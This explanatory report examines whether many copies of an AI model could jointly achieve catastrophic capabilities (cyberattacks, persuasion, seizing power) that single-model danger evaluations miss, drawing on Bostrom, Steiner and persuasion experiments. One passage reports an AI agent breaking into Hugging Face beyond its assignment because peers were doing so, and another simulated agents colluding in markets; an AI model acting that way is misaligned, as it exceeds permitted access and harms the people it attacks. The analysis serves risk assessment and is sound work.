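# Which catastrophic tasks many AI copies could share out, and which need a single more capable system

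## Copies, danger thresholds and the ways work can be combined

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers (the weights) plus the software that runs them. An *instance*, or copy, is one running process of that model, such as one conversation with a chatbot or one agent working through a programming job. Popular services run many instances of the same model at once, most of them unconnected. Instances form a *collective* when somebody combines their work, whether or not the instances exchange messages.

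Copies are cheap because most of the expense of a single instance is training, which the developer pays for once. Each further instance needs only chip time and electricity, whereas a second human expert takes about as many years of schooling as the first. A million instances working around the clock would still need a great deal of hardware. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes further advantages an AI workforce would have over a human organisation. The AIs can exchange information at very high bandwidth. If they are all copies of one model, they are less likely to work at cross purposes, and one coordinator can in principle deal with each of them directly, without layers of management.

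How much a group gains from adding members depends on the task. A million writers can share a million letters and finish in the time one writer needs for one letter. But if none of them can find a particular proof, adding more writers of the same ability will not help. This matters for safety because developers mostly judge how dangerous a model is by testing it as a single system.

### Danger thresholds

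Developers and outside evaluators usually specify an ability that would make a catastrophe appreciably more likely, then test whether a model has it. A model is *below threshold* if, tested as a single system, it falls short of the level that its developer or an outside evaluator treats as dangerous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains two such levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws of practical use to an attacker. A model reaches Critical if, using tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention.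 It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. OpenAI wants to prevent the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI runs automated tests with indicative scores set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for slower work, such as trials by human experts. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, names Astra as the first model the company places at Critical.

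OpenAI defines both cyber levels by what "the model" can do, and neither depends on a number of copies. The framework does allow for groups, however. It applies to "any agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier of capability, and testers are supposed to use the best available scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and sometimes helpers), which could well include a team of instances. The High level is itself partly about scale. OpenAI comes closest to counting copies in another category, AI self-improvement, where High means an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineering assistant. That more or less presupposes one instance per researcher. There is no similar measure for cyberattacks, so a tester could run one agent, find it short of Critical and stop, without considering what ten thousand of them could do. OpenAI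 does treat any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model may achieve in use. This seems right, but it doesn't indicate how far above the bound a large collective might get.

The wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. A more recent proposal focuses even more on the single model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, based on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. It has the same value whether one instance is running or a million, so a limit based on it alone would miss collectives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's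 chief scientist, concedes that perplexity already misses the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps, so the other evaluations would have to measure both.

### How separate work combines

The social psychologist Ivan Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, explained what a human group accomplishes by its task, its members' resources and motivation, and how they coordinate. Identical AI instances have much the same resources and roughly the same motives, so what they accomplish together depends mostly on the task and how they coordinate. In a 1972 book, Steiner classified tasks by the rule that turns members' contributions into a group result. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, applied this classification to teams of language models. In the formulas below,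 $y_i$ is member $i$'s contribution and $Y$ is the group's result.

On an *additive* task, the members' contributions add up: $Y = \sum_i y_i$. Writing letters is one example, and the standard one is a tug of war, which appears in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Social Situation* (2016). Twice as many equal members should produce about twice as much, minus whatever they lose by getting in each other's way. In human teams, output per person falls as the group grows, partly because of poor coordination and partly because people make less effort when others are working too.

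A *disjunctive* task depends on the best contribution: $Y = \max_i y_i$. Suppose a group is asked how much money a man makes if he buys a horse for 50 dollars, sells it for 60, buys it back for 70 and sells it again for 80. One member who works out that he makes 20 dollars is enough, provided that the others can see that the answer is right. In one study with this problem, only 80% of the groups that considered the correct answer adopted it. So a group needs *verification*, some way of checking a proposed answer, or it may discard a correct one.

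Fortuna and Bertalanič show that, even with perfect checking, the share of problems a team of independent agents solves rises as the team grows, but only towards the share that a single agent has any chance of solving. The proof in the earlier example is therefore out of reach only if each writer's chance of finding it is exactly zero. If the chance were one in a million, a large enough team would probably find it, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether a chance is that small or zero.

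The result of a *conjunctive* task depends on the worst contribution, $Y = \min_i y_i$. A group hiking up a mountain moves at the pace of its slowest member, and one slow worker holds back a whole assembly line.

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni draws nearly the same distinction in his newsletter, Experimental History, using plainer names that he picked up from a podcast. He applies them to whole fields, above all science, which he considers a strong-link problem. In a strong-link problem, overall quality depends on how good the best is. A country wins Olympic medals with its best athletes, however mediocre its other runners are. In a weak-link problem, quality depends on the worst. Excellent spark plugs don't help a car with a broken transmission, and one poisonous product spoils a food supply. The two vocabularies are compatible enough to merge. In a *strong-link task*, the result depends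 on the best attempt, so one success is enough. In a *weak-link task*, the result depends on the worst part, so every part must succeed.

Two things change when the members are copies of one model. The first concerns weak-link tasks. In a hiking party the weak link is a person, and the others can carry his pack. *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon teaching notes on Steiner's scheme, includes a similar remedy, which is matching members to parts of the work when it can be divided. With identical copies, there is no stronger member to take the hardest part. Different tools or instructions may help somewhat, but the weak link is now a step in the work that is equally hard for every copy.

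The second concerns averaging, which Steiner called a *compensatory* task. If everyone in a classroom guesses the temperature, the average is usually closer than most of the individual guesses, because some people guess high and others low. But copies of a model tend to err in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave order-of-magnitude estimation problems to several small, openly available models (3 to 20 billion parameters), in teams of up to 30 instances of the same model. On average across the models, a single instance came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and a team of 30 did so 33.4% of the time. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that all the samples of a model shared, and averaging cannot remove shared bias in a system of any size. A team of five different models did better than any of its members. Because the models were small and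 most of them answered before giving any reasoning, the exact figures may not carry over to frontier systems.

In Steiner's last type, the *discretionary* task, the group chooses its own rule for combining its members' work. Nearly every use of AI agents is partly discretionary, since whoever sets them up decides how to combine their answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore treat the types as descriptions of a combination rule rather than fixed properties of a benchmark.

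None of these rules determines whether steps must be done in order. A *parallelizable task* can be divided into parts that separate instances do at the same time. A *serially bottlenecked task* is held up by a step, or a chain of dependent steps, that extra instances can neither shorten nor supply. A weak-link task can be either kind. Ten factories can make an aircraft's parts at the same time, even though every part must work, but each worker on an assembly line needs the piece that the previous worker finished. A task that needs only one success can also be either kind. More searchers can find a lost ring faster, but a cook who adjusts a recipe after each tasting can't do all the tastings at once, even though he wants only one good dish. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) summarizes experimental evidence that teams of language models tend to gain on work that divides,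 and can do worse than a single agent on sequential or tightly coupled work because of communication overhead and coordination errors.

Real operations combine these kinds of work. If a gang wants to defraud a bank, writing ten thousand deceptive emails is additive work. Getting a foothold is a strong-link task, since one careless employee is enough. The rest is a weak-link chain, in which the gang has to log in, move the money and withdraw it, in that order and without a single failure. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each step is parallelizable than whether bank fraud as a whole is, and then to look for the step on which extra workers help least.

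### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues give the best-known argument that testing one model at a time may not be enough. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. They think AGI may first appear as a *patchwork*, a network of less capable agents that have complementary skills and tools and pass work to one another, with none of them generally intelligent. Much of the discussion of AI safety assumes instead that AGI will arrive as one powerful model.

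Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent delegates the search for news and company filings to a second. A third pulls the figures out of the filings, a fourth runs code to analyse the trends, and the first writes up the results. The group can produce the report although no member could do so alone. They expect economic incentives to favour such groups, because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks and cheaper specialists are good enough. They also warn that it might be unclear when a patchwork has arrived. Standard evaluations test a single system, so Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for tasks that a network of agents routinely solves but no member can solve alone.

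The paper illustrates this hypothesis with an example but reports no measurements of such a network. The example also favours the hypothesis, because some agent can do each step of the financial report and the group only has to route the steps to the right agents. This is a good reason to test groups as well as single models, but it does not show that a group can complete a step that none of its members can. The agents in the example also differ from one another, whereas copies of one model differ only in their tools and instructions.

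Other writers have made the parallel point about how agents behave rather than what they can do. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite simulated markets in which AI agents divided up the trade without being told to collude, a result that audits of one agent at a time would miss. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that well-behaved systems can form a badly behaved collective. He also quotes the message "task impossible, peers doing it" from one of OpenAI's own agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agent had recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but went along anyway.

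That break-in is also relevant to thresholds. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, took no part, so the agents responsible came from a model without that rating. It is unclear whether the number of agents mattered, since a single instance might have got in by itself.

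## Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between what a system gains from numbers and what it gains by thinking better. He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. Very different systems could fit that definition, so he divides superintelligence into three forms.

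### Three definitions

A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where Bostrom takes "much" to mean several factors of ten. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain) running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Physical events would seem so slow to it that a teacup would appear to take hours to fall to the carpet, so it would do better to work on digital objects.

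A *collective superintelligence* consists of "a large number of smaller intellects" that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

A *quality superintelligence* is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits the concept is murky because nobody has met a mind far cleverer than the cleverest human, so he explains it using minds that lack some human abilities. Chimpanzees have no complex language and can't plan far ahead, and he doesn't think a lack of speed or numbers fully explains this. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans by at least as much as humans surpass chimpanzees. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune although their minds work normally in most other respects. General intelligence evidently doesn't make up for the missing talent, and there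 may be other talents that every human lacks.

A system can have one form of superintelligence without the others. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes keeping an AI near human level by restricting its memory, clock speed or electricity, but warns that an AI with human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. A hardware cap also limits how many copies can run, so it would restrain speed and numbers more reliably than quality.

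### The bar for a collective

Under Bostrom's definition, a group is a collective superintelligence only if it far outperforms every current cognitive system, and he counts firms, countries and even humankind among these. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind debates about AGI, contrasts this with accounts that look for intelligence only in individuals. Bostrom says that humankind would not meet the definition if its population grew by 50%, or if schools taught six hours of material in four. Corporations don't meet it either. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes them as strong examples of collective intelligence that can design every part of a smartphone, but only because the work can be split into pieces that one person can handle.

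Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one Newton or Einstein is born for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, along with a vast number of people who are slightly less talented. He expects new ideas and technologies to appear there very quickly.

AI instances could also become extremely numerous. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down to 10. Ten more years of this growth would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion, so for each instance that can run today, there could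 be 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. But this assumes that instances stay the same size. Genewein and colleagues point out that more advanced models may each need much more computing power, and that developers may spend a large share of the total on research.

They also set a lower bar than Bostrom does. They informally call a system superintelligent if it is more capable than large organisations of humans, and they treat large collectives of agents as one of four routes to superintelligence. The other three are scaling up present methods, finding new ones, and having AI improve AI.

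Even the lower bar may be too high for judging danger, because a collective can be dangerous without meeting it. A million instances of a model as able as an ordinary office worker would be a workforce the size of a large city's. They would be far less capable than humankind as a whole, and Bostrom would not call them a superintelligence. But OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent the deaths of thousands of people, and far smaller groups of humans have killed that many.

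Bostrom calls a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal a *copy clan*. A billion copies might pool their memories every hour, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned. They would need to store knowledge in a compatible format, which copies of one program are most likely to do. Bostrom thinks a sufficiently integrated collective could become a single unified mind, and thus a quality superintelligence. There is therefore no sharp line between a tightly integrated collective and a quality superintelligence, and his claims about the limits of collectives concern loosely integrated ones.

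Bostrom doesn't assume that a collective superintelligence would be wise. It might invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business, but neglect precautions against its own destruction and then collapse after a short burst of growth.

### Problems that break into checkable parts

According to Bostrom, collectives excel at problems whose parts different members can work on in parallel and verify independently. For example, engineers can build separate components of a space shuttle, and staff can run separate branches of a hamburger chain. Whether the parts can be verified independently can matter more than the number of workers.

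Suppose a lock has 30 dials with ten digits each and opens only when every dial is right. There are $10^{30}$ combinations, so sharing the work among a million people would hardly help, because each would still have $10^{24}$ to try. Now suppose that each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. One person needs at most 300 tries, and 30 people who take a dial each need at most ten. In general, with $n$ dials of $k$ digits, the clicks reduce the work from $k^n$ tries to $kn$.

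To divide a long problem, a collective must recognise correct parts. This is a stricter requirement than in Steiner's horse-trading problem, where the group had to recognise only a correct final answer. An attacker can easily test whether a finished exploit works, but that test doesn't help much in choosing which half-finished exploits to continue.

Bostrom thinks some problems might be out of reach for any loosely integrated collective, however large. These problems would have many interdependent parts and no steps that members could verify separately, and they might require concepts too deep or complicated for present-day humans. He suggests some kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough as examples. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone.

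The Proust example illustrates the idea but doesn't establish that such problems exist in science or warfare. Bostrom says only that there might be such problems and that we can't see clearly what they all are. It would be hard to prove that a particular problem was one of them, because even if a thousand workers failed, a million might succeed, or someone might later find a way to divide the problem.

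### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom uses the term *direct reach* for what a form of superintelligence can do itself. He doubts that the three forms have a definite ranking by direct reach, because much depends on how fast a speed superintelligence is or how clever a quality superintelligence is. Other things being equal, speed superintelligence is best at long series of steps that must be done in order, and collective superintelligence is best at tasks that can be split up and done in parallel or that call for many perspectives and skills. He considers quality superintelligence "in some vague sense" the most capable form, because it could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the other two.

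*Indirect reach* also includes what a system can do by first building something else. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could, over time, develop the technology to create the others, so each can eventually bring about whatever the others can do. For example, a collective superintelligence that can't solve a problem could build a quality superintelligence that can.

The argument is easier to examine in symbols. Let $D(X)$ be the set of tasks that a system $X$ can do itself. The indirect reach $I(X)$ contains $D(X)$, the tasks of every system that $X$ can build, the tasks of every system that those can build, and so on. If a speed system $S$, a collective $C$ and a quality system $Q$ can each build the other two, then

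$$I(S) = I(C) = I(Q),$$

even though $D(S)$, $D(C)$ and $D(Q)$ differ. Everything rests on one particular task, building a system of another form. That task must lie in the builder's own direct reach, or in that of something it can build along the way. If building a quality superintelligence takes an insight that no number of smaller minds can supply, the collective never gets started and the equality fails.

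The claim that "no number of copies could do this" is therefore only about direct reach. Suppose a developer shows that neither one instance of a model nor a million working together can design a certain weapon. The instances might still train a better model that could design it. Bostrom notes this exception in brackets, saying that a loosely integrated collective can't solve such problems "other than by first amplifying its own intelligence". To rule out the weapon altogether, the developer would also have to show that the copies can't build the better model, or can't do so before someone stops them.

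Bostrom's argument has two limits when applied to models that are not superintelligent on their own. First, he claims equal indirect reach for systems that are already superintelligent, and a million modest instances may not be. They are closer to present-day humanity, which he puts in the same class only on the supposition that we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. Second, he sets no deadline. He argues that superintelligences of any form could create the other forms sooner than we could create any of them, but "sooner" might mean a week or a century, and a group of instances that needs a century is much less worrying. The practical question is therefore how well the instances can do AI research, which a later section covers.

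### Whether a faster mind can replace a larger group

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, examined Bostrom's three categories in *Superintelligence 5*, her 2014 notes for an online reading group on his book. She notes that a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Collective intelligence seems to her less a separate kind of improvement than a way to get faster or better results. Unlike speed, it requires someone to divide the task and the members to communicate, and it doesn't make any single piece of work finish sooner. She concludes that a comparably fast system should be able to do anything a collective can, at least as well.

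A fast mind can replace many people by doing each person's share in turn. If a job needs a thousand people for an hour, one mind at a thousand times human speed can do each share in 3.6 seconds and finish in the same hour, without sending any messages. But a thousand people can't always replace one fast mind, because when each step needs the result of the one before, most of them would be waiting at any given time. Grace's own example is looking up a fact on the internet, which a person at ten times normal speed would do ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one.

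Grace considers one counterexample: groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. This is a large part of what makes human groups useful. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of making a pencil, which involves many processes, each with skills that take a long time to learn. Members of a group can also catch one another's mistakes before everyone follows a wrong idea. Grace answers that a single fast system could use varied approaches at different times. That seems right if the system can learn the different skills and leave its earlier habits behind, since speed alone would not correct a persistent blind spot.

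For copies of one model, the counterexample is weaker still, because the copies start with the same knowledge and, as Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation experiment suggests, much the same blind spots. A thousand identical instances therefore have little advantage over one instance running a thousand times faster, at least for purely intellectual work. Physical work is different, because one fast mind would still need a thousand bodies to be in a thousand places. But it's usually easier to run more instances than to make one a thousand times faster, so people may well use many slower copies anyway.

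*Superintelligence 5* also points out that companies and governments move more slowly than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react as quickly as any individual would. But the thinking that makes Target smarter than an individual went into its procedures and incentives, perhaps over months or years. A collective can therefore be impressive at what it has prepared for, yet respond to a surprise no faster than one member would.

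One commenter on Grace's notes disputed Bostrom's MegaEarth example. He argued that we may have a thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna, but not a thousand Mozarts, because a field can absorb only so much new work. Another replied that earlier generations had taken the easier discoveries. Neither settled the matter, but the first objection shows that Bostrom's count of geniuses leaves out the work a collective must do to notice what its 700,000 Einsteins have found.

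### Whether quality is only speed

One objection to treating quality as a separate form is that a person with unlimited paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. If a quality superintelligence is a program, the person could in principle work out every answer it would give. On this view, it differs from a human only in being enormously faster.

But the person would first have to get hold of the program. There are $2^L$ possible programs of $L$ bits, so trying them one by one is feasible only for very short programs. If someone supplied the right one, the intelligence would be in the program, and the person would be very slow hardware. Extra people would speed this up only where steps of the program can run in parallel.

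Better thinking can make the time a problem takes drop suddenly, and by different factors for different problems. Take the sum of all whole numbers from 1 to a billion. At one addition a second, adding them in order takes about 32 years. Somebody who knows that the sum of the first $n$ whole numbers is $n(n+1)/2$ needs a few minutes with a pencil. Working a thousand times faster would cut the 32 years to about 12 days, which is still far slower than using the formula. The gap widens as $n$ grows, so no fixed increase in speed can match the formula for every $n$.

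Having more people can sometimes make up for a missing idea. Because the sum splits into parts, a million people could each add a thousand of the numbers in about 17 minutes, then combine their subtotals in pairs in 20 further rounds. Neither a million people nor a millionfold increase in speed would help with the silent 30-dial lock, but someone who discovered a way to feel each dial catch would open it in minutes.

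The objection is therefore correct about what is computable in principle, but it does little to weaken Bostrom's claim. He says that some problems are beyond speed and numbers "for all practical purposes", which allows that a large enough amount of either would solve them. For a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, a task that would take a million copies longer than the age of the universe is little different from an impossible one.

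### What humans have that chimpanzees lack

Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and the lesson people draw from this about AI copies depends on how they explain it. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo attributes it to cultural evolution rather than to any single human being clever enough to take over the world. Millions of humans gradually accumulated and passed on knowledge until the human collective was far more intelligent than any of its members.

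Ngo expects something similar with AI. A developer that trains only one AGI will still have strong incentives to copy it to get more work done, and to let the copies share what they learn. He calls the result a *collective AGI*, many AIs that work together roughly as people do. Its members are fairly similar and may start out identical. Each is generally intelligent, unlike the specialists in Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork, so it can switch roles.

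Bostrom gives more weight to the individual mind. He notes that many distinctly human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. Ants lack these abilities despite living in large, well-ordered societies, and chimpanzees and dolphins don't acquire them even with intensive human training. Whales and elephants probably have more raw computing power than we do, so brain size alone doesn't explain the difference. He concludes that human achievements depend significantly on particular features of the human brain.

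The hunter-gatherers are weaker evidence than they seem. A band of 30 people still has a language, tools and techniques that many earlier generations developed, so it doesn't show what human minds can do without a collective behind them. The ants and the trained chimpanzees are more convincing, because they have organisation or teaching and still don't get far. The two accounts are still mostly compatible. Bostrom accepts that technological civilisation would be impossible without humanity's massive advantage in collective intelligence. Ngo says that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans collaborating, because evolution would have optimised the parts of the one brain to work together. A change in individual brains probably made cultural accumulation possible, and that accumulation then produced most of the visible progress.

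A more sceptical view is that copying adds very little capability in the relevant sense, because it produces more work but not work of higher quality. OpenAI made its 2023 model GPT-4 by training a new system, not by running several copies of its predecessor GPT-3 together, and GPT-4 was more capable than ten copies of GPT-3 would have been. The comparison is plausible, but it covers only a small group of copies of an early model, and OpenAI's choice of method doesn't show what larger groups can do. More work of the same quality can also be dangerous. If one system finds a serious security flaw every couple of months, thousands of copies may find thousands of flaws in the same time.

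These views lead to different predictions about identical copies. If Ngo is right about what made humans powerful, what the copies can achieve depends heavily on whether they can communicate and remember. A million instances that each hold one conversation and keep nothing from it would not accumulate knowledge. But if instances can record what they learn and later ones can build on it, the group's ability might keep rising long after a test of one fresh instance would have ended. Evaluators would then have to watch a group for weeks or months, and increase its size, to find where its ability levels off.

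On Bostrom's account, contact and memory will help a group of copies only up to a point on some tasks. If a model lacks a talent that a task requires, every copy lacks it, just as a million chimpanzees would have no more grammar than one. But where a model already has the necessary talents, many copies should achieve a great deal, as the many people on MegaEarth do. On the sceptical view, the limit comes earlier, and larger groups will complete more tasks but hardly any harder ones. An evaluator could begin to test the three views against each other by checking whether a growing group solves problems that no instance ever solves alone, and whether it keeps solving harder ones as its shared notes improve.

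Copies also differ from the early humans in Ngo's comparison. Cultural evolution needs variety, because people try different things and others adopt what works. Identical instances start with less variety and have to get it from chance, different instructions or different experiences. But they are much better at passing on what they learn. As AI Impacts observes, teaching someone a task often takes less effort than having them work it out, and for AI, teaching might become as easy as copying a file. A group of copies could probably spread a discovery faster than any human society has, but would make fewer of the discoveries that go against the model's tendencies.

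## Tasks where output adds up: persuasion, labour and seizing power

On an additive task, $n$ instances that each produce $v$ together produce about $nv$, provided that nothing else runs short. Suppose the work also uses up something the collective can't copy, such as money, customers or factory time, and there is only enough of it for a total output of $L$. Then

$$Y \approx \min(nv,\ L).$$

For example, if one instance can translate 50 documents a day and clients send in 10,000 a day, the first 200 instances add 50 documents each and the 201st adds nothing. In practice, the limit is usually less abrupt, because a growing workforce serves the easy customers first and then has to look for reluctant ones.

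Which resource runs short depends on the task. Every collective of AI copies needs chips and electricity. Propaganda also needs people's attention, and an armed takeover needs weapons and somebody to operate them.

More copies increase a collective's *reach*, meaning how many people, firms or machines it can deal with at once, but they don't improve any single act. A thousand instances can send a dull letter to a thousand times as many people without making it more persuasive. Judging how far an AI campaign could shift public opinion requires knowing both how much a single conversation changes people's views and how many conversations the campaign can get. Researchers have learned a lot about the first and much less about the second.

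### The effect of a single conversation

The most thorough test so far comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

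The human persuaders had money at stake and, in most groups, time to prepare. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the comparison chat did, more than any human group managed.

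| Human persuaders | Number | Shift beyond the comparison chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, the researchers gave returning debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

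The AI's advantage seems to come from speed, in Bostrom's sense, and the experiments give little reason to think it argued better in any other way. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words, while the AI averaged 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number predicted persuasion very well. The accuracy of the claims hardly mattered, since participants were largely unable to tell true ones from false ones.

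Adding more instances to the same conversation would probably not help much. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims added about four points. If the pattern continued, another four points would take more than a hundred claims in one chat. It makes more sense to have extra instances talk to other people. Even the slowed-down AI is impressive here, because it was as good as some of the best debaters in the world, who are limited in number.

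A fourth experiment tested behaviour rather than opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. These sums are small, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that larger donations or votes might be harder to influence.

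The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

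*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) supports the main result with a different comparison. In two survey experiments with seven models, AI chatbots shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. But these experiments also measured only the effect on people who were already paying attention.

### Getting ten million conversations

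Suppose a campaign wants a 14-minute conversation with each of ten million voters. One instance working without a break can hold about 103 of these a day, so 10,000 instances could finish in ten days. Matching that pace would take about 29,000 human canvassers working eight hours a day. The labour in this task adds up across copies, so having many copies makes that part easy.

But the campaign also needs ten million people who are willing to talk to it for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, ten million conversations would cost £28 million for participants alone, and many voters would refuse anyway. Doubling the number of instances would halve the time the campaign needs, but it wouldn't persuade more people to take part.

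In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. They used two survey experiments and a simulation exercise to compare the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. They concluded that ordinary methods were much easier to scale, because it was hard to get many people to talk to a chatbot about politics. They didn't expect chatbots to pose a substantial threat to democracy yet, but thought the risk would grow as more people used them.

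That growth has been rapid, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the audience that an outside campaign would struggle to find. By changing which positions its chatbot argues for, it could influence far more people than a propagandist with the same number of instances. An evaluator should therefore ask who controls the instances as well as how many there are.

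Ben Tappin, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that reach usually matters more than persuasiveness. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas even a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. Running many AI copies is supposed to multiply reach, but it multiplies the number of messages sent, and reach depends on how many people read them.

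### When more messages stop working

A campaign that runs out of new people can return to those it has already reached. If every conversation moved a person by the same $v$ points, ten conversations would move them by $10v$. But suppose each has only a fraction $r$ of the effect of the one before. After $k$ conversations the total is

$$v(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{k-1}) = v\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r},$$

which never exceeds $v/(1-r)$. If $r$ is one half, no number of conversations moves a person more than twice as far as the first did.

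Nobody knows $r$ for conversations with AI, and there isn't a reliable figure even for ordinary media. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) gave people short articles from partisan news outlets and surveyed them again in later weeks. One article could still have an effect a week later. Their first experiment began with 7,393 people, but they would have needed an unrealistically large sample to find out whether a second article added to the effect of the first. Of the earlier studies they review, one found that a second exposure had a smaller effect than the first, and another found that repetition might have no further effect.

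Repetition can even backfire. In an experiment summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people saw repeated messages about climate change. Those who already distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support climate policies, while those who trusted it became more supportive. A campaign that repeats the same message to everyone could therefore lose some people while winning over others.

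There is some evidence from real campaigns. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a study of a propaganda website that began using AI and then published many more articles on more topics. Readers found the new articles as persuasive as the earlier ones and the site just as credible. In the notation above, $n$ rose and $v$ didn't fall. But the readers were study participants, so the result doesn't measure how many people the extra articles actually reached.

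An older case suggests that producing more posts may not persuade more people. During Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, which human workers ran, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. More posts of the same kind would mostly have gone to the same small group. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect that, even with AI, most people will go on consuming little political news and durably changing public opinion at scale will remain difficult. Their forecast may be wrong about people who get their news from chatbots, but it fits the little field evidence there is.

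### Coordinated accounts

The messages discussed so far each work separately, but a group of AI accounts might persuade more people than its messages would individually if readers take the accounts for separate people who happen to agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this danger. Bostrom is one of its 22 authors.

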